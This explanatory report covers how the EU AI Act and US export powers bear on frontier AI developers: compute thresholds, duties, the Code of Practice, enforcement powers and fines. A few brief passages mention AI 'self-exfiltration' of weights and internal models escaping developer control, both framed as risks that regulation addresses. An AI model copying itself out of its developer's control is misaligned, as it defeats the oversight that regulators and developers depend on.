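# How the EU AI Act and national governments put pressure on frontier AI developers, and how the developers adapt

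## The labs, the laws and the governments involved

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a few, most of them American, and they sell access to the same models across most of the world. Several governments can therefore put pressure on each of them at once. The European Union (EU) has the AI Act, a 2024 law that governs AI systems and the models inside them. The United States has export and national-security powers, which it can use against its own companies. Other countries have their own rules, and some states want sovereign AI, meaning models, computing capacity or control that no other state can withdraw.

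OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are based in San Francisco. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's Californian parent company. Meta, which owns Facebook, is also Californian, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is American too. Amazon and Microsoft, both based in Washington State, train their own models and run cloud services through which other labs reach many of their customers. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral AI, in Paris. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba, both in Hangzhou.

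*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. When France hosted the G7 summit in June 2026, it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral AI, along with several start-ups. Mistral AI is the only one of the six named companies whose parent company is in Europe.

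### What a general-purpose model is

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer tunes by training the model on data. Many older models did one job, such as reading number plates, but a general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of jobs, and other companies can build it into many kinds of product. The legal definition in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, is close to this but excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. *Recital (99)*, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, gives large generative models as the typical example because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many purposes.

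The AI Act distinguishes between a model and the product built on it, which it calls an "AI system". ChatGPT is a product, and a GPT model underneath it writes the answers. A bank's help desk, a programming tool and a tutoring app may all run on one model from one lab. The lab is then responsible for the model, and each company for the product it built.

The Commission, the EU's executive body, uses training compute as a stand-in for "a wide range of tasks", which is hard to measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset typically takes that much compute.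 There can be exceptions both above and below the threshold.

A second threshold is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models have extra duties. The leading labs' flagship models are in this class almost by definition, and the Commission can also include a model that used less compute but has equivalent capabilities or impact.

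### One model, many jurisdictions

A lab usually trains one version of a model and serves it to everyone over the internet. For example, a student in Berlin might put a question to a tutoring app made by a company in Dublin. The app sends the question through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's, to a model that a San Francisco lab runs on Amazon's servers. The student is on the EU market, and the app maker is an EU company with its own duties. The lab and the cloud company are American suppliers with a customer abroad. If the student and the app maker were in Nairobi or Seoul instead, local law would replace EU law, but American law would still apply.

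An AI lab can block a country or switch off a feature there, but it uses the same weights, training data and much of the same safety testing for all its users. If one government demands a change to any of these, the change is likely to affect customers elsewhere.

### How the AI Act reaches companies abroad

Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced by ETO Agora, an archive of AI laws, covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the provider is based inside or outside the EU. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, for money or free of charge.

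In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) listed what it counts as placing a model on the market. A lab does so if it makes the model available to European customers through an API, a chatbot on a website, an app in an app store, a cloud service, a download or a copy on the customer's own machines, even if the lab has no office, staff or server in Europe. A model used only inside the company may also count if the company relies on it for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

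The EU AI Act can reach a lab that sells only to non-European companies. If a lab supplies its model to a firm in Texas, and the firm builds it into a product that it sells in Spain, the Commission treats the model as on the EU market and the lab as its provider, unless the lab has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU. In that case, the Texan firm becomes the provider. A foreign lab can therefore avoid the Act by giving up the European market, so the EU's leverage over it depends on how much it wants to sell there.

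A lab from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative before it places a model on the EU market. This person or firm, based in the EU, deals on the lab's behalf with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission bases its enforcement on its guidelines, but they do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, sets out one accepted way to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Four large American labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it, as did Mistral AI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

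A separate rule covers AI systems that run abroad but whose output people use in the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of four African countries, gives the example of a credit score produced in Lagos or Nairobi that a European lender relies on. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says this rule also covers general-purpose models, but the wording of Article 2 limits it to providers and users of AI systems. Organisations that the Act does not clearly cover may still face its demands through contracts, when a European customer or a multinational parent company asks for evidence about data quality, testing or cybersecurity. If the product is built on someone else's model, much of that evidence can come only from the lab that trained the model.

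Other EU laws can apply to the same product. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X over Grok, after manipulated sexually explicit images appeared on the platform. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### How a government reaches its own companies

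A developer's home government can regulate it as an exporter or supplier, wherever its customers are, because the company and its managers are on that government's territory.

An export control is a government restriction on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. The US Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*) defines "export" to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States. An engineer in California who sends controlled technology to a colleague in London therefore exports it, even if both work for Google. The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer who shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague at the next desk may therefore need a licence as well. The deemed-export rules do not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent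 residents, according to *Deemed exports*, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls.

These rules matter to a lab only once the government has placed its technology under control, which can happen quickly and out of public view. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for example, the Commerce Department can write privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction.

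The US government is also a large customer. If it finds that a supplier is a security risk, it can issue a supply-chain risk designation, which limits the use of that supplier's products in government work. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

A lab can escape the AI Act's rules for models by giving up its European customers, but it cannot escape its home government by leaving a market. The EU can close only its own market to a model, while an American export order can cut off customers in every country outside the United States, including those in Europe.

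### Three kinds of risk

Government pressure can hurt a developer in three ways. One is legal risk, the risk of a fine or a binding order. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

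Operational risk is the risk that a company has to withdraw a model, delay it or offer different versions in different regions. On 12 June 2026 a US order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). LBC, a British broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions."

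Reputational risk is the risk of losing the trust of customers, investors or the public. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents that had made headlines worldwide, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Reputational harm is the hardest of the three to measure, because bad headlines do not prove that anyone stopped buying. It is also hard to separate from legal and operational harm. The June order was a legal command that led to an operational shutdown the same day, and customers who lost access could as easily have blamed Washington as Anthropic.

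### Timeline, August 2024 to December 2026

The stages of the AI Act below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes made by the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not change when the duties for general-purpose models, or the enforcement of those duties, began. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the steps by which the package passed, and the law firm Paul, Weiss gives the dates of the documents the Commission published in July 2025.

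Bove (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, covered the end of the American controls on Anthropic's models in summer 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first of these requests, which are formal demands by the Commission for documents or answers from a provider. Just Security dates the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk to February 2026, while Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) dates it to March.

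| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | European Commission |
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's first bans on certain AI practices begin to apply | European Commission |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice | Paul, Weiss |
| 18 July 2025 | The Commission publishes its guidelines on general-purpose models | Paul, Weiss |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply | European Commission |
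| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus | Future of Privacy Forum |
| January 2026 | The Commission opens an investigation into X over Grok | Help Net Security |
| February or March 2026 | The US government designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Just Security; Arab News |
| May 2026 | The European Parliament and the Council reach agreement on the AI Omnibus | Future of Privacy Forum |
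| 2 June 2026 | A US executive order sets up voluntary government access to frontier models before release | Tanner and colleagues |
| 5 June 2026 | President Trump signs a memorandum on AI in national security | Tanner and colleagues |
| 12 June 2026 | The US government orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models | Anthropic |
| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic announces that the US government has relaxed the controls | Bove |
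| July 2026 | Twenty-nine countries sign an agreement to establish the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization | Tanner and colleagues |
| 2 August 2026 | The EU's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models begin | European Commission |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | Mätzler |
| November 2026 | The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of safety incidents | Uuk |
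| 2 December 2026 | EU bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material begin to apply | European Commission |

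## What the EU AI Act requires of model developers

A developer's duties under the AI Act depend mainly on how much compute it used to train its model. Above 10^23 FLOP, the developer must usually document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, it must also test the model for large-scale dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

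### When a model counts as general-purpose

The threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the Act itself. The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

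The Commission suggested 10^22 FLOP in an earlier draft, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft with the final text. It raised the figure tenfold because academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of the small models it had based the draft figure on purely for research, and it did not think these models represented the ones the Act should cover.

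Models above the threshold are exceptions if they do only a narrow job. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, sharpen images, play chess or forecast the weather. The Commission may add benchmark tests later.

### Working out the compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

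C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (also called weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two happen when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters.

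Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the systemic-risk threshold. The table compares this model with a much smaller one and with two real models that the European Commission describes without naming.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Likely class |
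|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | General-purpose, with systemic risk |
| Small example | 10 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | General-purpose |
| Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below the threshold |
| Commission's Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | General-purpose |

Model C has less than a sixth of Model A's parameters, but its developer trained it on about eleven times as much data, so Model C is over the threshold and Model A is not.

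The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. This makes no difference for the large example, because even the lowest possible figure is about 2.5 × 10^25. The true figure for the small example could be anywhere from 0.84 × 10^23 to 1.56 × 10^23, so its developer could not be sure whether the model was above the threshold.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Other developers can work from their hardware instead, multiplying the number of chips by the number of seconds the chips ran, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. One of the Commission's examples took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 50% use, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

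To check a model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the developer has to add up nearly all the compute that improved it, including fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of artificial training data. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. In distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, it can also leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model could therefore stay well below the threshold and still have much of the larger model's ability.

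### When a model carries systemic risk

*Article 51* contains the presumption about models above 10^25 FLOP and gives the European Commission the power to add equivalent models. A training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission must change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but the text in force in July 2026 still had the original figure. The Commission's standard for "most advanced" rises as the best models improve, so a model just over the threshold becomes less likely to meet it.

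The Commission can add a distilled model, or any other model that is more capable than expected for its compute, to the systemic-risk category. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

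The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. Providers usually learn this first. Labs reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to send its notice once its plans showed that the model would pass 10^25 FLOP, possibly months before release. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how the lab estimated it. A lab whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use in case the total passes it later.

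The provider can argue in its notice that the model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence. The European Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, size, training data and expected use of tools. It will then decide whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It will not accept the argument that a model is safe because the developer has added safeguards. In its view, such a model still carries systemic risk, and the safeguards are part of managing that risk.

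A provider that contests the systemic-risk label must still meet the extra duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for systemic risk. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

If the Commission has designated a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must publish and keep updated a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

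### When a company modifies someone else's model

Many companies take a lab's model and train it further on their own data. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. A bank that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of its own documents would use about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today, but expects more to do so as companies use more compute for them.

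A company that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

If the original model carries no systemic risk, the new provider must document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original carries systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to carry it too, and the new provider must meet all the extra duties, including notification. These rules do not apply to a lab's further work on its own model, because the Commission treats everything after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

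### The duties in Articles 53 to 55

The table lists the main duties. The open-source exemptions in the last column are available only for models without systemic risk.

| Duty | Article | Models covered | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | 53(1)(a) | All general-purpose models | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | All general-purpose models | Yes |
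| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | All general-purpose models | No |
| Public summary of training data | 53(1)(d) | All general-purpose models | No |
| Authorised representative, for providers outside the EU | 54 | All general-purpose models | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | 55(1)(a) | Systemic risk only | No |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | 55(1)(b) | Systemic risk only | No |
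| Reporting of serious incidents | 55(1)(c) | Systemic risk only | No |
| Cybersecurity | 55(1)(d) | Systemic risk only | No |

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires model developers to prepare two sets of documents. The first, which the AI Office can request at any time, covers the model's design, training, test results, computing resources and energy use. The second is for companies that build products on the model, and must explain what the model can and cannot do in enough detail for those companies to meet their own duties.

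EU copyright law lets rights holders opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis that AI training involves. A provider's copyright policy must include a way to detect and honor these opt-outs. The public summary of training data follows a template from the AI Office.

A provider outside the EU, such as an American lab, must appoint an authorised representative in Europe by written mandate, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Under *Article 54*, the representative must give up the role if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, and must immediately tell the AI Office why.

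The Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four short, general duties. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents "without undue delay", and secure both the model and the hardware that holds it. The wording of *Article 55* has not changed since the EU adopted the Act.

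The European Commission interprets "serious incident" broadly to include events that a model directly or indirectly leads to, such as serious harm to someone's health or disruption of critical infrastructure. The term also covers serious security breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain these models if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any resulting gap in compliance.

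### Exemptions

Developers of open-source models can avoid the documentation duties and the need for a representative if they meet the European Commission's strict definition of open source. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. The weights, the design and information on how to use the model must all be public. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, or if it requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence. A developer also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows users paid advertisements. Developers may still restrict dangerous uses, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

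Even a genuinely open model loses these exemptions if it carries systemic risk. The Commission reasons that publishing the weights provides a good deal of transparency but does not make a highly capable model safe. Publishing the weights also reveals little about the training data, so developers of every open model must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

Article 2 of the Act, which ETO Agora reproduces, exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. It also exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. A lab that sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry therefore still has all its duties for the public version.

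### Models used only inside a company

The Act is less clear about what a lab must do when it trains a powerful model and never sells it. Most of the duties depend on placing a model on the EU market, and only some internal use counts as that. Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and the European Commission took the same position in its 2024 answers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not repeat the point in their passage on internal use.

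Suppose a lab trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses it only to write code for its next model. The Commission could argue that the Act applies to this model, citing recital 97 and the duty to notify it before training is complete. It could also argue that the internal model is essential to the lab's next product. The lab could reply that recitals help interpret a law but cannot create duties by themselves, and that the Act excludes research and development before release. Both readings are plausible, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

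The answer matters in practice because some dangers do not depend on a model's release. Thieves could steal an internal model's weights, and the model could escape its developer's control or help its developer build a more dangerous successor.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice sets out procedures for meeting duties that the Act states only briefly. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first two are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

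The Transparency chapter is largely a form on which a provider records the information the Act requires. In the Copyright chapter, signatories agree to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automated programs may not copy. They also agree to address copyright infringement in their terms of use and to name a contact for complaints, according to *Transparency, copyright, security* by the law firm Kennedys.

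The safety chapter is much more demanding. Its authors, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a process that a signatory must complete at least once before it puts a model on the market:

1. **Write a framework.** The signatory describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and who in the company is responsible. It must confirm this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.
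2. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory has to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other risks specific to its model, and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
3. **Analyse them.** The signatory tests the model, including with open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
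4. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The signatory defines measurable tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin in case its tests have missed something or its safeguards fail.
5. **Proceed, or stop and fix the problem.** If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse some requests or giving access only to vetted users.
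6. **Report to the AI Office.** A Model Report explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. It includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

After release, the signatory runs lighter tests at set points, monitors how people use the model and reviews its framework at least once a year. It must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

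The weakest point of this process is that the developer sets its own tiers and judges its own model against them. The AI Office can read the reasoning and challenge it, but the Code contains no limit that applies to all developers. The process is still stricter than what most labs did before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices" and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

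The Code only partly resolves the question of internal models. Signatories promise not to continue developing or using a model whose risks are unacceptable, even before release. But the full assessment and the Model Report are due before a model goes on the market, so a lab that never releases a model may never have to produce them.

### How quickly developers must report incidents

The Act says only "without undue delay". The Code gives a number of days for each kind of incident, counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved:

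- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, violations of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the 2-day and 15-day limits, and BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the 5-day limit. BCLP, a law firm, attributes the deadlines it lists to the AI Act, but Article 55 has no such numbers. A developer that has not signed the Code is bound only by the Act's general wording.

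According to ALLAI, a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the reporting period, at least for critical infrastructure. A lab may therefore have to report before it knows what went wrong. To make reporting easier, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal doubts that this will always hold in practice, but it compares the rule with data-breach reports under EU privacy law, which do not automatically lead to penalties. The Commission has also published a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

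### Who signed, and what signing changes

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, the Canadian developer Cohere, and the German companies Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

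Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. The Code is a stopgap until European standards bodies produce technical standards. Companies that follow those standards will be legally presumed to comply. For now, signing mainly affects how the AI Office supervises a company. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may count this in their favour when it sets a fine.

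A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties but must show in its own way that it meets them. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access to their models. Even a company that rejects the Code may therefore have to measure itself against it. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, it expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with all three chapters in another way, according to Mätzler.

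### Why Meta refused

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, the day the Commission released its guidelines, that it would not sign the Code of Practice (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He argued that it would hold back both frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on it.

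The complaint about uncertainty has some support. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the Code leaves several questions open, such as the criteria for reporting serious incidents, and that its requirements may conflict with companies' existing procedures. It also notes that the gaps give companies some leeway. The European Commission replies that signatories have more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. The comparison is probably right, because a company that writes its own method cannot know in advance whether the AI Office will accept it.

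Meta also complains that the Code goes beyond the Act. Whether it does depends on what counts as going beyond. The Code is certainly more detailed than the law, since Article 55 does not mention five random samples or a 30-day limit on delaying publication. But the Act requires "state of the art" evaluation without defining the term, so someone has to decide what it means in practice. Because the Code is voluntary, Meta can propose another method that achieves what the Act requires.

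### Why xAI signed one chapter

xAI explained its decision on X at the end of July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would seriously harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions were overreach.

xAI refused to sign the Copyright chapter of the voluntary code, so it is not bound by that chapter's specific promises, such as its rules for web crawlers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because Article 53 of the Act requires both. xAI's objection to the copyright rules is therefore partly an objection to the Act itself. The Commission replied that xAI must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

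## How the EU enforces these duties

Model developers' duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could do little more than ask for cooperation. AI Office staff met providers to discuss how each company assessed and reduced the risks of its models, in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found that year's supervision very cooperative.

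On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to compel developers to comply with these duties. It says it still prefers to try dialogue first, and it reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

### The scale of powers

The table runs from the mildest power to the most severe.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
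| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers | Ask for more time |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model itself, with as much access as the lab's own staff have | Object to outside experts who are not independent |
| Required measures | 93 | Require the provider to comply or to add safeguards | Offer binding commitments |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Limit the model's availability or take it off the EU market | Offer binding commitments; go to court |
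| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | See the evidence, reply in writing and go to court |

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. For example, it can fine a company for breaking a duty without having evaluated the company's model.

**Requests for information.** Under Article 91, as reproduced by Better Regulation, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider must already keep and any other information needed to judge compliance. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request.

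Refusing to answer a Commission request is itself an offence, so a company that has met all its other duties could still be fined (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a gentler procedure, in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered, and the company risks a fine only after that. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

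**Evaluations.** Under Article 92, the Commission can test a model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) require the Commission to issue a decision that specifies what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. The Commission can ask for access through an API, but also for the source code, the weights and the servers that run the model.

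The Commission can also order the lab to switch off logs that record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the lab could see the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

The Commission may hire outside experts for this work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object in writing if it thinks an expert is not independent. The independence rule is sensible, but it may shrink the pool of candidates, since people who can test frontier models have often learned how by working for the labs.

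**Measures and withdrawal.** Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also require safeguards. It can restrict a model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall the model. The provider can try to avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If the provider breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

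In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must point at first sight to an infringement.

**Fines.** Before fining a provider under Article 101, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. It can see every document the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets blacked out. Normally only outside lawyers and experts, whom the provider names in advance, may read the full file, so a lab's own engineers may never see some of the evidence against it. The provider can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase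 it.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the offence or, if the offence is continuing, from the day it stops. Each step of its investigation, even a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. Time spent in court does not count. Suppose a lab's offence ended on 1 July 2026 and the Commission sent it a request on 1 October 2026. The Commission could impose a fine until October 2031, and further steps could extend that deadline to July 2036.

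### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine depends on the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, T:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the same two limits. The maximum is €15 million if turnover is €500 million or less, and 3% of turnover if it is higher.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
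|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The maximum fine would take a larger share of a small developer's turnover than of a large one's. For a large developer, every extra €1 billion of turnover adds €30 million to the maximum fine.

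Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. The maximum fine on that turnover is about $12 billion. But Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention parent companies, so Google could argue that only the turnover of the subsidiary that provides the model counts.

Actual fines may be far below the maximum. The Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and the fine must be proportionate.

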